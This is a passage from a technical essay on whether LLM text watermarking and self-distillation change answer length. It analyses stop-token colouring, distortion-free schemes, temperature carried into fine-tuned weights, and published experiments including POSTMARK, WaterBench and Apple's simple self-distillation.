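A fixed detection rate for all text would change this. Suppose regulators required providers to catch 95% of marked texts while flagging 1% of unmarked ones. If we extrapolate from the 400-token results with the square-root rule, a typical answer would need about 1,000 tokens. It would probably need more, because the measured gains from length were smaller than the rule predicts. A provider with no better watermark would then have a strong reason to pad its answers.

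The current rules could come to give providers a reason to lengthen text. If the 200-token threshold falls, the duty will cover shorter answers, which are the hardest to detect. Interoperable detectors will make it easier for outsiders to compare providers, and a provider that does badly may want to improve its results. National authorities can also review a provider's internal tests and could come to treat a low detection rate as a failure to comply. But the drafters expect the threshold to fall only as detection improves, which would reduce the need for extra length.

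Providers that haven't signed the Code must show by other means that they comply. They can't assume that a 150-token answer is exempt, because the Guidelines' own exemption for short outputs looks much narrower than 200 tokens, with examples such as single words and captions. They can still argue that reliable detection isn't technically feasible at 150 tokens.

### "No extra tokens" and average length

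Anthropic says its watermark "produces no extra tokens." This could mean that the watermark inserts nothing into the text or that it doesn't make answers longer on average, and these two claims need different evidence.

Anyone with access to Claude can check the first claim by looking for hidden characters and comparing the number of tokens billed with the visible text. Nemecek and colleagues say this is the only one of Anthropic's assurances that outsiders can test on Claude itself, and they report that it holds. But these checks can't settle the second claim. If the watermark led Claude to write 300 tokens instead of 250, the bill would still match the text, and every token would be an ordinary word or part of one.

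There is good theoretical reason to believe the second claim too. A distortion-free watermark preserves the probability of each complete response when averaged over keys, so it also preserves the average length. However, Anthropic hasn't disclosed its exact configuration, and a real system uses particular keys, not an average over all possible ones. If many answers end with the same stock sentence, their last four tokens are the same, so the stop token gets the same scores each time. A given key could then make Claude slightly more or less likely to stop there for every user. These effects should mostly cancel out across different phrases, but theory alone doesn't show how completely.

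Llama's correctness on code fell by 3.1 points, even though a distortion-free watermark shouldn't change average correctness either. The particular keys, the implementation or chance could explain the drop. Any of them could also affect length, which is a reason for some caution here.

Testing the second claim directly requires comparing answers from the same model to the same prompts with and without the watermark. Only Anthropic can produce both sets for Claude on demand. Comparing a new Claude model with an older one wouldn't work, because their training also differs. A better option might be an older model to which Anthropic added the watermark after August, such as Opus 4.5. Someone who had saved its answers from before the change could rerun the same prompts with the same settings, although Anthropic might also have changed other things about how it runs the model.

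Such a test would need many answers. If the lengths of repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 30% of the mean, a researcher with 500 pairs of answers would have about a 75% chance of detecting a 5% change in average length at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 1% change with the same probability would take about 12,500 pairs. Nemecek and colleagues generated suitable pairs for their two open-weight models but did not report response length.

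## Does watermarking lengthen text as it is written?

Some watermarks lengthen text. A strong green-list watermark can keep a model from stopping, and a method that inserts words into finished text almost always makes it longer. A distortion-free watermark, the kind that Google and Anthropic use, should leave length unchanged on average if it doesn't reuse its random numbers. Few experiments can confirm this, because researchers often fix the length of the texts they test.

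### When the stop token is red

A green-list watermark puts the stop token on the green list in some contexts and the red list in others, as it does with any other token. Many answers end with a full stop, so when the lists depend only on the previous token, the stop token's colour after a full stop matters most for length. If it is red after one full stop, it is red after every full stop in every answer marked with the same key.

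Suppose a model has a 0.2 probability of stopping at each sentence end, and the other tokens' probability is split equally, with 0.4 on green tokens and 0.4 on red ones. A boost of δ = 2 multiplies each green token's weight by about 7.4, so if the stop token is red, its probability falls to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 × 7.4) = 0.056.

If it is green, its probability rises to

(0.2 × 7.4) / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.4 × 7.4 + 0.4) = 0.31.

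The average answer is then 17.8 sentences long when the stop token is red and 3.3 when it is green, compared with 5 without a watermark. Averaged over keys, the length is about 10.5 sentences, roughly twice the original, although the average stopping probability h falls only from 0.2 to 0.18. This happens because average length is 1/h, so a red stop token adds 12.8 sentences while a green one removes only 1.7.

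Most of this increase comes from giving the stop token the same colour at every sentence end. If it got a new colour each time, both colours would occur within a long answer, and the average length would be 1/0.18, or about 5.5 sentences. Hashing several previous tokens has nearly this effect, because the words before the full stop vary.

Molenda, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *WaterJudge*, found this problem in real outputs. They watermarked news summaries from BART, a small summarisation model, and Zephyr-7B, a chat model, and translations from mBART. They varied the green list from 0.1% to 90% of the vocabulary and δ from 0.5 to 8. BART and mBART usually wrote 60 to 80 tokens. With the key they used, the stop token was red after a full stop whenever the green list held less than 40% of the vocabulary, and outputs with these smaller green lists and a high δ were much longer than the others.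 Zephyr's outputs also grew, but less.

Molenda and colleagues consider the problem serious only for very strong watermarks, whose outputs were mostly unusable anyway. This may be because a summariser is almost certain to stop once it has covered the article, and a moderate δ lowers that probability only slightly. The table gives the probability of stopping when the stop token is red and the other tokens' probability is again split equally.

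| Without a watermark | δ = 2 | δ = 4 | δ = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.056 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
| 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

At δ = 2, the watermark has a large effect only when the model could reasonably have kept writing. That is probably more common when an assistant answers an open question than when a model summarises a news article, so I'd be cautious about applying reassuring results from news summaries to assistants.

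They also compared three keys chosen to give the stop token different colours after a full stop. The choice of key affected the length of BART's summaries, but at δ = 3 and δ = 6 it changed their quality scores by at most 0.02. Another language model scored the summaries, and it didn't consistently score the longer ones lower. The key that always made the stop token red gave slightly better detection on average. A developer who chose a key by testing only quality and detection could therefore unknowingly pick one that lengthens text.

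### Measured lengths

In *POSTMARK*, Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024) compared the lengths of marked and unmarked text for several watermarks. The models continued passages from Wikipedia, and the figures are average token counts over 500 outputs, before and after watermarking.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B Instruct | Mistral-7B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green list | 240 → 227 | 251 → 235 | 315 → 588 |
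| Green list that never changes | 238 → 251 | 260 → 262 | 318 → 321 |
| Exponential (Gumbel-max) | 233 → 270 | 259 → 283 | 317 → 248 |
| Synonym replacement | 240 → 245 | 251 → 256 | 315 → 321 |
| PostMark | 240 → 381 | 251 → 431 | 315 → 552 |

PostMark adds its watermark to a finished text rather than through a decoding rule. It uses a secret table to choose words that suit the text's meaning, then prompts a second language model to rewrite the text with those words in it. The detector checks how many of the words are present. The chosen words amounted to 12% of the original word count, but the texts grew by 59% to 75%. Each chosen word therefore came with five or six words of added text, even though the prompt told the rewriting model to keep the increase as small as possible.

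A method that inserts words lengthens the text unless it removes at least as many. Sometimes a new word can replace an old one, as when "quit" became "resign from". Otherwise, the new word needs a new phrase or sentence around it. In one example, the rewriting model added "an armor of resilience" to a description of a Colorado mountain. In another, it followed an account of a man planting explosives with a sentence praising his planning. Both additions are padding because a reader could do without them.

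PostMark withstands paraphrasing better when it adds more words. When Chang and colleagues raised the insertion rate from 6% to 30% for GPT-4's text, the share of marked texts they could still detect after a paraphrase rose from 21% to 98%. A model acting as judge rated the marked text at least as good as the original in 84% of cases at the lower rate and 55% at the higher one. A watermark that replaced words with synonyms added only about 2% to the length, but it almost never survived paraphrasing.

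Watermarks that act during sampling did not affect length consistently across models. The ordinary green list shortened the Llama models' texts by 5% to 7% but nearly doubled the length of Mistral's. The exponential scheme lengthened the Llama texts by 9% to 16% and shortened Mistral's by 22%.

A stop token that is red for one model and green for the other could produce this pattern. The green list depended on a single previous token, and δ was 4, twice the usual value. Llama and Mistral have different vocabularies, so the same key can colour their stop tokens differently. But this is a guess, because the comparison doesn't report the stop token's colour. It also gives only averages, so a few very long texts could account for much of the increase in Mistral's average.

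The results for the green list that never changes are some evidence against this explanation. That list, also used with δ = 4, gives the stop token the same colour everywhere, so going by the five-sentence example, length should change a lot whichever colour it is. But the two instruct models' texts grew by only about 1%. Perhaps it was usually almost certain where these models would stop, as in the bottom row of the table of stopping probabilities, but that makes it harder to explain why Mistral's text nearly doubled in length.

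Guo, Smith and Uchendu (2025), in *Signature vs. Substance*, tested four watermarks on one small model and found slightly shorter text under all of them. Unmarked texts averaged 1,403 characters, while the averages for the four watermarks ranged from 1,281 to 1,370. The green-list watermark produced the shortest texts, 9% below the unmarked average. About five of those nine percentage points came from shorter words, which averaged 4.17 letters instead of 4.44. These results are only weak evidence that the model stopped earlier, but they show no sign of padding.

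### Repetition up to the length limit

A strong watermark can also trap a model in a loop. In *WaterBench*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2023) found watermarked answers that repeated phrases such as "Ghana supplies", usually up to the maximum length. They suggest that the watermark may lower the probability of the stop token, and that a green list that depends on a short context can favour the same words repeatedly. Both causes can act together.

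Suppose "supplies" is green after "Ghana", and "Ghana" is green after "supplies". Each time the model writes one of these words, the watermark applies the same green list as before, which boosts the other word. Language models also tend to continue patterns already in the text, which strengthens the loop. To leave the loop, the model has to pick a different token despite the boost to the repeated one.

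The watermarks in these tests were extremely strong. Tu and colleagues adjusted each one until it was detectable in about 95% of marked texts, averaged over nine tasks. For Llama-2-7B, the resulting soft watermark had a green list of only 10% of the vocabulary and δ = 10, which multiplies the weight of each green token by about 22,000. It was this strong partly because some tasks needed answers of only two or three words. A weaker soft watermark, detectable in about 70% of texts overall, was detectable in none of the short factual answers.

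The soft watermark also ruined the answers in other ways. On open-ended instructions, a judge model preferred Llama's answers to those of a reference model 54.7% of the time without a watermark, but only 0.6% of the time with the soft watermark. A provider would notice this damage long before it worried about padding. Tu and colleagues give examples of repetition but don't count how often it occurred, so its frequency at ordinary settings is unknown.

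Models without a watermark can also get stuck repeating themselves. Chang and colleagues limited the base Llama-3 model to 300 tokens because its unrestricted text often became repetitive and sometimes ran past 8,000 tokens. Looping in watermarked text is therefore evidence that the watermark causes it only if the unmarked model loops less often.

Text that repeats in a loop may raise a watermark's detection rate. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* reports that when watermarked code failed its tests, it often ended in repeated code or text, which artificially raised the detection rate. A developer who tuned a watermark on detection alone could therefore favour settings that cause loops. Counting each repeated sequence only once reduces this problem.

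Longer texts don't always give better results, though. *DHMark* (2026) tested another watermark on texts of 500 to 3,000 tokens and found no further gain in robustness at 3,000. The paper suggests that very long texts repeat themselves and so add less independent evidence, but it doesn't test this explanation.

### Why a distortion-free watermark should preserve length

A distortion-free watermark preserves the average probability of each token, including the stop token. To get from single tokens to whole answers, suppose the random numbers at different positions are independent. The average probability of an answer with tokens x₁ to xₙ is then

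P(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(stop | x₁ … xₙ),

exactly as it would be without the watermark. The probability that an answer has n tokens is the sum of P(x) over all n-token answers, so it doesn't change either. The watermark therefore preserves the whole distribution of lengths, including the share of very long answers.

The guarantee is relative to ordinary sampling at the same settings, so a temperature or top-p setting that lengthens answers will still lengthen them with the watermark on. If a provider raised the temperature to give the watermark more entropy, any resulting change in length would come from the temperature.

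The argument also fails if the random numbers repeat. In a one-round tournament with scores that depend only on the previous token, each key gives the stop token the same score after every full stop. If the tokens with a score of 1 have a total probability of G, a token with probability p wins with probability p(2 − G) if its score is 1 and p(1 − G) if its score is 0. In the five-sentence example, the stopping probability is then either 0.28 or 0.12. These average exactly 0.2, as the definition requires, but the average length is 3.6 sentences if the stop token's score is 1 and 8.3 if it is 0, or about 6.0 over all keys.

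SynthID-Text avoids this by switching the watermark off when a context recurs. Here, that would change the stopping probability only at the first sentence end and leave it at 0.2 at every later one. The two average lengths would be 4.6 and 5.4 sentences, which average to exactly 5.

| Watermark in the five-sentence example | Stop token favoured | Stop token disfavoured | Average over keys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
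| None | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Green list, δ = 2, same colour every time | 3.3 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tournament, same score every time | 3.6 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Tournament, switched off for repeated contexts | 4.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

Repetition can have a more extreme effect on Gumbel-max sampling, because its random numbers completely determine the next token. If those numbers depended only on the preceding full stop, and the model's probabilities were the same at every sentence end, every answer would stop after its first sentence under one key in five and would never stop under the other four. Real probabilities change as the text goes on, which breaks many such loops.

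This may explain why the exponential scheme changed length in the tests by Chang and colleagues. The scheme is a form of Gumbel-max sampling, so it shouldn't affect average length if it uses new random numbers at each step. But they made the random numbers depend on only one previous token, and found that the scheme's outputs were excessively repetitive with another small model.

Even when text doesn't loop, a single key can fix an answer's length. With simple Gumbel-max sampling, the same prompt and key always give the same answer, so everyone who enters that prompt gets an answer of the same length, which may be longer or shorter than the model's average.

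The most direct evidence that the choice of watermark has little effect on length comes from the post-hoc study, published in December 2025. The researchers had models rephrase passages with five different watermarks and compared the length of each output with that of its source. Length depended mainly on the model and hardly at all on the watermark. A model with 135 million parameters often wrote passages much longer or shorter than the source, while larger models stayed close to the original length.

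The paper doesn't describe a comparison with unmarked rephrasings, so an effect on length common to all five watermarks would not show up. One of the five, WaterMax, comes fairly close to an unmarked control because it leaves the token probabilities unchanged. It samples several short drafts of the next few tokens and keeps the one with the highest watermark score. Its rephrasings were similar in length to those of the other four, which makes a large common effect less likely.

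Rephrasing is also a very easy test of length control, because the source sets how much there is to say, whereas an open question leaves that to the model. In the same study, small models with stronger watermarks missed the length limits more often, so a watermark may affect length more when it is strong and the model is weak. I think the results are good evidence that ordinary watermarks don't greatly lengthen rephrased text, but weaker evidence about an assistant's answers.

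### Tests that fix the length

Researchers fix the length of test outputs to compare watermarks fairly, since a watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. But this also removes most of the evidence about how watermarking affects when a model stops. Kirchenbauer and colleagues banned the stop token in their tests with greedy decoding and beam search (which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable), because beam search tends to produce short texts. Those tests therefore can't show whether the watermark delays stopping.

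In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) generated about 200,000 pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked texts in eleven languages to test six watermarks, including SynthID-Text. They required every output to have between 100 and 200 tokens, so an answer that would have grown from 200 tokens to 400 would look unchanged. Without that limit, an experiment of this size could have detected very small changes in length. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) compares texts of matched length, at lengths from 100 to 300 tokens.

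A length limit can also make a large effect look small. In the five-sentence example, the green list with a fixed colour raises the average length over keys from 5 sentences to 10.5, an increase of 110%. If the program cuts every answer off at ten sentences, the averages become 4.5 and 5.5, an increase of only 23%. The 300-token limit on the base Llama-3 model may have had a similar effect. Its unmarked texts averaged about 240 tokens, so no watermark applied during sampling could have raised that average by more than about 25%.

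Filtering by length has the same drawback. The post-hoc study's main results leave out any rephrasing that is less than 75% or more than 125% as long as its source. This helps in comparing quality, but it removes the outputs whose length changed most, which are the most relevant here. The study's separate analysis of length is useful because it includes them.

### Keeping the stop token out of the watermark

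A developer can prevent the direct effect on stopping by exempting the stop token from the watermark. Leaving its logit alone isn't enough, because the boost to green tokens would still lower its probability, just as if it were red. Making the stop token green everywhere would shorten the average answer in the example to 3.3 sentences.

The program should instead use the original probability to decide whether to stop, and apply the watermark only to the choice among the other tokens. In the example, the green boost multiplies the total weight of the other tokens by (0.4 × 7.4 + 0.4) / 0.8, or 4.2. Multiplying the stop token's weight by 4.2 as well brings its probability back to 0.2, whichever key is used. This shouldn't make detection harder, because the stop token isn't part of the visible text and the detector doesn't have to count it.

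A watermark that exempts the stop token can still affect length. It changes which words the model writes, and those words can lead the model into a longer explanation or a loop in which it is unlikely to stop. A developer could look for such effects by testing several keys on the same prompts, with a high length limit. The post-hoc study tested 50 keys for each setup to find one with accurate false-positive rates, and a similar test could reject keys that lengthen answers.

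## Can decoding settings become part of a model's weights?

Researchers have good evidence that decoding settings can become part of a model's weights. If a developer fine-tunes a model on text sampled at a low temperature, the model will keep writing as if the temperature were low, even after the developer resets it. Its chance of stopping changes along with every other probability, so answers can get longer or shorter, depending mainly on how likely stopping was compared with the alternatives. The fullest study of this effect doesn't report how long the answers were.

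### How fine-tuning copies a decoding rule

Fine-tuning on sampled text usually minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens in the training examples, where p is the probability the model gives each token. Suppose a decoding rule picks a token with probability q at some point in the text. The average loss there is lowest when p equals q for every token. Each training step changes a token's logit roughly in proportion to q − p, so the model's probabilities move towards those the rule produced.

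A model trained on the planet answers sampled at temperature 0.5 therefore still stops with probability 0.145 instead of 0.2 after the developer goes back to plain sampling.

Training a model on its own plain samples has no such effect, because q equals p from the start. Zhang and colleagues at Apple show that the expected update is then exactly zero. A sampling rule can become part of the weights only if it changes the average probabilities, as a temperature other than 1, truncation or a distorting watermark does.

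The model also has to train on the stop token. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small Qwen model on its own attempts at coding tasks, with the tokens that end each response included in the loss. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so the decoding rule shouldn't have changed the model's tendency to stop. But the program running the tasks supplied the end tokens. If such a program adds an end token to a response that was cut off by a length limit, the model learns to stop wherever the limit fell.

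Machine translation provided an early example of a decoding rule passing into weights. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained a small student model on translations a larger teacher produced with beam search. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A student trained on human translations scored 14.7 with greedy decoding and 17.6 with beam search. The student trained on the teacher's output scored 18.9 and 19.0, so beam search barely helped it. Its greedy translation carried 16.9% of the total probability on average, compared with 0.9% for the student trained on human translations. The teacher's greater skill could explain the higher scores, but it doesn't so easily explain why the gap between the two decoding methods nearly disappeared.

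### Apple's simple self-distillation

Zhang and colleagues call their method simple self-distillation. They took about 10,000 competitive programming problems, sampled one solution per problem from a model, and fine-tuned the same model on those solutions. They filtered out only empty responses and one-line stubs, and didn't run the code or check whether it was correct.

Training improved all six models' scores on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 42.4% of them on the first attempt before training and 55.3% after it. On the hard problems, its score rose from 18.3% to 33.6%.

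| Model | Temperature of training samples | Temperature in use, before and after | Solved on first attempt, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 0.9 → 0.7 | 12.7% → 16.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 0.7 → 1.1 | 34.0% → 41.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 0.7 → 0.9 | 42.4% → 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 54.5% → 57.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 66.1% → 68.2% |
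| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 69.1% → 74.4% |

Changing the temperature without any training did not achieve the same result. The original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the range of temperatures tested.

Their explanation is that programs contain two kinds of position. At a "lock", such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, and a low temperature helps suppress the others. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, several tokens could lead to a good solution, and a high temperature helps the model try more of them. A single temperature has to compromise between the two. Training on truncated samples removes wrong tokens at the locks but keeps several good options at the forks, which makes a higher temperature safe to use.

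They illustrate this with a small simulated task that requires getting one fork and three locks right. Training raises the probability of the correct token at each lock from 75% to 94.8%. With plain sampling, the chance of passing all three locks would therefore rise from 42% to 85%. The best temperature for the whole task rises from about 0.64 to 2.09. The end of a sentence can be a lock or a fork, depending on how clear it is whether the answer is finished.

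The quality of the samples mattered surprisingly little. One test used samples drawn at temperature 2 without truncation. About 62% of them contained no extractable code, and some that began sensibly turned into gibberish in several languages. The model trained on this text still solved 48.1% of the problems. It seems to have learned more from the changed probabilities than from the sampled programs.

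The study is strong evidence that sampling settings can change a model's later behaviour. It doesn't establish whether answers got longer or shorter, because neither the main text nor the appendices report output length or the probability of the stop token.

Other parts of the procedure could affect length. Filtering out empty responses and stubs removes some of the shortest examples. The sampler could generate up to 128,000 tokens, but training sequences held only 65,536, so any longer response would have had to be cut short or left out. A model can also carry habits from programming into other tasks. After training, Llama often answered competition maths problems with a block of code and no final number. A model trained on its own long programs might similarly give longer answers to ordinary questions, whatever the temperature.

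### Effective temperature

If a model has copied samples drawn at temperature T₁ and a developer then runs it at T₂, the two settings raise each original probability first to the power 1/T₁ and then to the power 1/T₂:

(p^(1/T₁))^(1/T₂) = p^(1/(T₁T₂)).

Training a model on samples drawn at temperature T₁ and then running it at T₂ gives the same result as running the original model at T₁ × T₂, which Zhang and colleagues call the effective temperature. For example, training on samples drawn at temperature 2 and then running the model at 0.5 gives an effective temperature of 1, which restores the original distribution. The length of the model's answers therefore depends on both temperatures.

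The experiment used Qwen3-30B-Instruct, with five training temperatures from 0.5 to 2, evaluation temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, and no truncation of the training samples. A curve based only on the product of the two temperatures explained about 75% of the variation in scores, and it peaked where that product was near 1.2.

A high temperature raises the probability of thousands of bad tokens. Truncating the samples teaches the model to avoid them, which temperature can't do. In the same experiments, which used shorter training runs than the main results, the best score with truncation was 49.7%, higher than in any run without it.

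The formula assumes that the model copies the sampled probabilities exactly. If it did, training without truncation would be equivalent to changing the decoding temperature. Yet the model trained on near-gibberish scored 48.1%, while changing the decoding temperature alone gave at most 43.5%. Either the decoding tests left out the equivalent settings, or the model did not copy the probabilities exactly. The calculations below assume exact copying, so they predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

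### What happens to the chance of stopping

Suppose that at the end of a sentence, the model either stops, with probability 0.2, or continues with a particular token, with probability 0.8. The odds of stopping are then 0.25. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T.

If a model has the same 0.2 probability of stopping at every sentence end, its average answer is 5 sentences long. One round of training on samples at temperature 0.5 squares the odds of stopping, which lowers the probability to 0.059 and lengthens the average answer to 17 sentences. A second round squares the odds again, which lowers the probability to 0.004 and lengthens the average answer to 257 sentences. A single round at temperature 2 instead takes the square root of the original odds, which raises the probability to 0.33 and shortens the average answer to 3 sentences.

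The effect reverses if the model was already more likely to stop than to continue. One round at temperature 0.5 raises a stopping probability of 0.8 to 0.94, and a second round raises it to 0.996. One round at temperature 2 lowers it from 0.8 to 0.67.

With more than two options, the effect of temperature depends on how the stop token's probability compares with that of each other token. In the third row below, the model is four times as likely to continue as to stop, but the probability of continuing is split equally among sixteen tokens. The stop token is therefore the most probable single token, and a low temperature raises its probability.

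| Options at the sentence end | At the start | One round at 0.5 | Two rounds at 0.5 | One round at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop 0.2, one other token 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Stop 0.8, one other token 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.67 |
| Stop 0.2, sixteen other tokens at 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| The planet example | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.051 | 0.21 |

A formula in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues shows that a small drop in temperature makes a token more likely if its log-probability is above the average for the distribution. If h is the stopping probability, the stop token becomes more likely when −log₂ h is less than the entropy. In the planet example, h is 0.2, so −log₂ h is 2.32 bits. The entropy is 2.04 bits, so the stop token becomes slightly less likely.

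An average of 257 sentences is unrealistic because a model becomes more likely to stop once it has covered the question. Suppose instead that the stopping probability is 0.2 after each of the first four sentences and 0.8 from the fifth onwards. The average answer is then 3.5 sentences long at the start, 4.5 after one round at temperature 0.5, and 5.0 after two. Further rounds add almost nothing, because the model already nearly always continues to the fifth sentence, where stopping becomes more likely than continuing. The extra sentences are padding if the shorter answers would have served the reader just as well.

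Apple's settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct could shorten some answers and lengthen others. Before training, the recommended settings were a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8. If the stop token has a probability of 0.2 and a single continuation has 0.8, these settings remove the stop token. After training on samples drawn at temperature 1.6 with the same top-p, and with decoding at temperature 0.9, the model would stop there with a probability of 0.28. If sixteen continuations shared the 0.8 equally, the same change would lower the probability of stopping from 0.38 to 0.21. Only measurement could show which effect is larger.

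### When truncation removes the stop token

Welleck and colleagues show that a model will always finish under plain sampling if its stopping probability stays above some fixed positive value, however small. Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p remove this guarantee because they can exclude an unlikely stop token at every step.

Their proof is about a model whose weights stay the same. Fine-tuning on truncated samples can make the exclusion last. If K is the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the rule kept, Zhang and colleagues show that the loss at each position is

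−log K + the cross-entropy among the kept tokens.

The first term falls as K approaches 1, so training lowers the probability of every token the rule removed, including the stop token if it was one of them. The probability never reaches exactly zero, but the lower bound that guaranteed an ending gets smaller.

In the planet example, a model trained on samples drawn with k = 2 would learn to almost never stop after that sentence. Removing a token that had a 20% chance of appearing is a large change. With a temperature of 0.5, it would take two rounds to lower that chance even to 5%.

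Truncation can also make a model more likely to stop. If the stop token has a probability of 95% at some point, top-p sampling at 0.9 removes every other token, and a model trained on the samples learns to stop there every time. This gives answers with a clear ending some protection against padding. The risk is greater with open questions, where the probability of stopping may stay modest for many sentences. Some samples will then reach the length limit without a stop token. Discarding them removes the longest examples from the training data, but keeping them trains the model on text that never ends.

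Welleck and colleagues propose always keeping the stop token among the candidates. When they did this with small recurrent networks, nearly all of the remaining texts ended. They tested it only for writing text, not for producing training samples. In the planet example with k = 2, the candidates would be "It", "Its" and the stop token, and the stopping probability would be 0.235. A model trained on these samples would write slightly shorter answers than the original.

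They also suggest that models fail to finish partly because ordinary training never uses a decoding rule, and that scoring whole decoded texts during training might help. Simple self-distillation does use a decoding rule in training, but its loss doesn't penalise samples that never end.

### Repeated training on a model's own output

Small changes can add up over repeated rounds of training on model output. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia text. They then trained nine further generations of each, using the previous generation's continuations of passages as training data. Each generation started from the original pretrained weights, so changes could pass from one to the next only through the sampled text.

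The table gives the diversity of text from the first and last generations. A low score means the text repeats phrases. Human text scores 88.8.

| Decoding rule | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 87.4 → 47.4 |

A temperature of 0.9 has little effect on a single text, but it produced very repetitive text after nine rounds of training. We should expect this if temperatures multiply exactly, because nine rounds at 0.9 would then be equivalent to a single temperature of about 0.39 (0.9⁹). In the two-option example, nine rounds would lower the stopping probability from 0.2 to 0.027 and lengthen the average answer from 5 sentences to 37.

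Drayson and colleagues couldn't observe an effect like that because they used continuations of 256 tokens. Their results do show that the effects of a mild setting can build up through text alone, and readers don't need the repeated phrases. In this experiment, they trained only on machine-written text. Earlier work they cite found that enough human text in the training data can prevent this kind of decline, so a developer who mixes the two should see less of it.

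With plain sampling, SmolLM2 hardly changed, as expected when the average update is zero. GPT-2's text stayed varied, but its score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7. The update is zero only on average, and only if the model fits its samples perfectly. A finite sample misses some rare tokens, and errors from one generation become training data for the next. Stopping probabilities could drift in the same way, but there is no reason to expect them to drift towards longer text.

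### Self-distillation that shortens text

Some forms of self-distillation make responses much shorter. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies methods in which one model is both teacher and student. The student sees only the problem and writes a response. The teacher also sees extra information, such as the correct solution, and supplies target probabilities for each token of the student's response.

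On 100 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 13,054 tokens on average without help and 1,873 when its prompt included a full solution. When the prompt included only the solution's final write-up, without the reasoning, the average was 12,036. The model had less to work out when the prompt included the reasoning, and expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from about 183 per response to 9.

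Training then made the student's responses shorter too, although the student had to solve problems without seeing the solution. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, fell by about 40% in relative terms. Responses shrank further when the researchers let the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. As the student became more confident, so did the teacher, which then trained the student to be more confident still.

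This is evidence against any general claim that self-distillation lengthens text, but it doesn't contradict the effect of decoding settings, because Kim and colleagues sampled the student's responses at temperature 1 and the change in the targets came from what the teacher could see. Most of the tokens saved were reasoning text. The final write-ups extracted from the unaided responses averaged only 640 tokens, so the large drop in length is only weak evidence about padding in visible answers.

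They also fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. Training on responses written without the solution, which averaged about 12,000 tokens, changed accuracy on the AIME only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on responses written with the solution, which averaged about 2,000 tokens, lowered accuracy to 20.2%. The first result fits the theory that a model learns little from its own ordinary samples. The second suggests that training a model to imitate shorter responses can remove text it needs to reach the right answer.

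Better performance doesn't reliably indicate whether a model's outputs have become longer or shorter. Kim and colleagues note that earlier work with an informed teacher raised scores on LiveCodeBench v6, the benchmark in Apple's study, while making outputs much shorter.

Extra information may not always favour short responses, though. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* examines training in which the teacher sees a correct response sampled from the model itself. This can make the most common kinds of response even more common, much as a low temperature does. If most of a model's correct responses were long, such training could make the short ones rarer, even if every response were sampled at temperature 1.

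## Do models trained on watermarked text inherit longer answers?

A model trained on watermarked text usually inherits a trace of the watermark. It should also copy the length of that text, so a watermark that lengthened the training examples would lengthen the new model's answers. This is mostly an inference, because the experiments on this kind of training measured whether the watermark survived, not how long the answers became. The evidence is better for marks made of visible text, such as a follow-up question at the end of each answer, because a model that learns such a mark learns to write the extra words.

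### Training on marked samples

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can learn to generate watermarked text without a special decoding rule. In the paper's sampling-based watermark distillation, a teacher model generates text with the watermark on, and a student model is then fine-tuned on that text in the ordinary way. This should work for the same reason that a model fine-tuned on text sampled at a given temperature learns to reproduce the effect of that temperature.

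Llama 2 7B served as both teacher and student. The teacher generated 640,000 samples of 256 tokens, or about 164 million tokens. Each student then generated 5,000 passages of 200 tokens with plain sampling, and the researchers ran the watermark detector on them. The table gives the median p-value, which is about 0.5 for unmarked text.

| Watermark | Previous tokens hashed | Teacher | Student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
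| Green list, δ = 2 | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Green list, δ = 2 | 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.3 |

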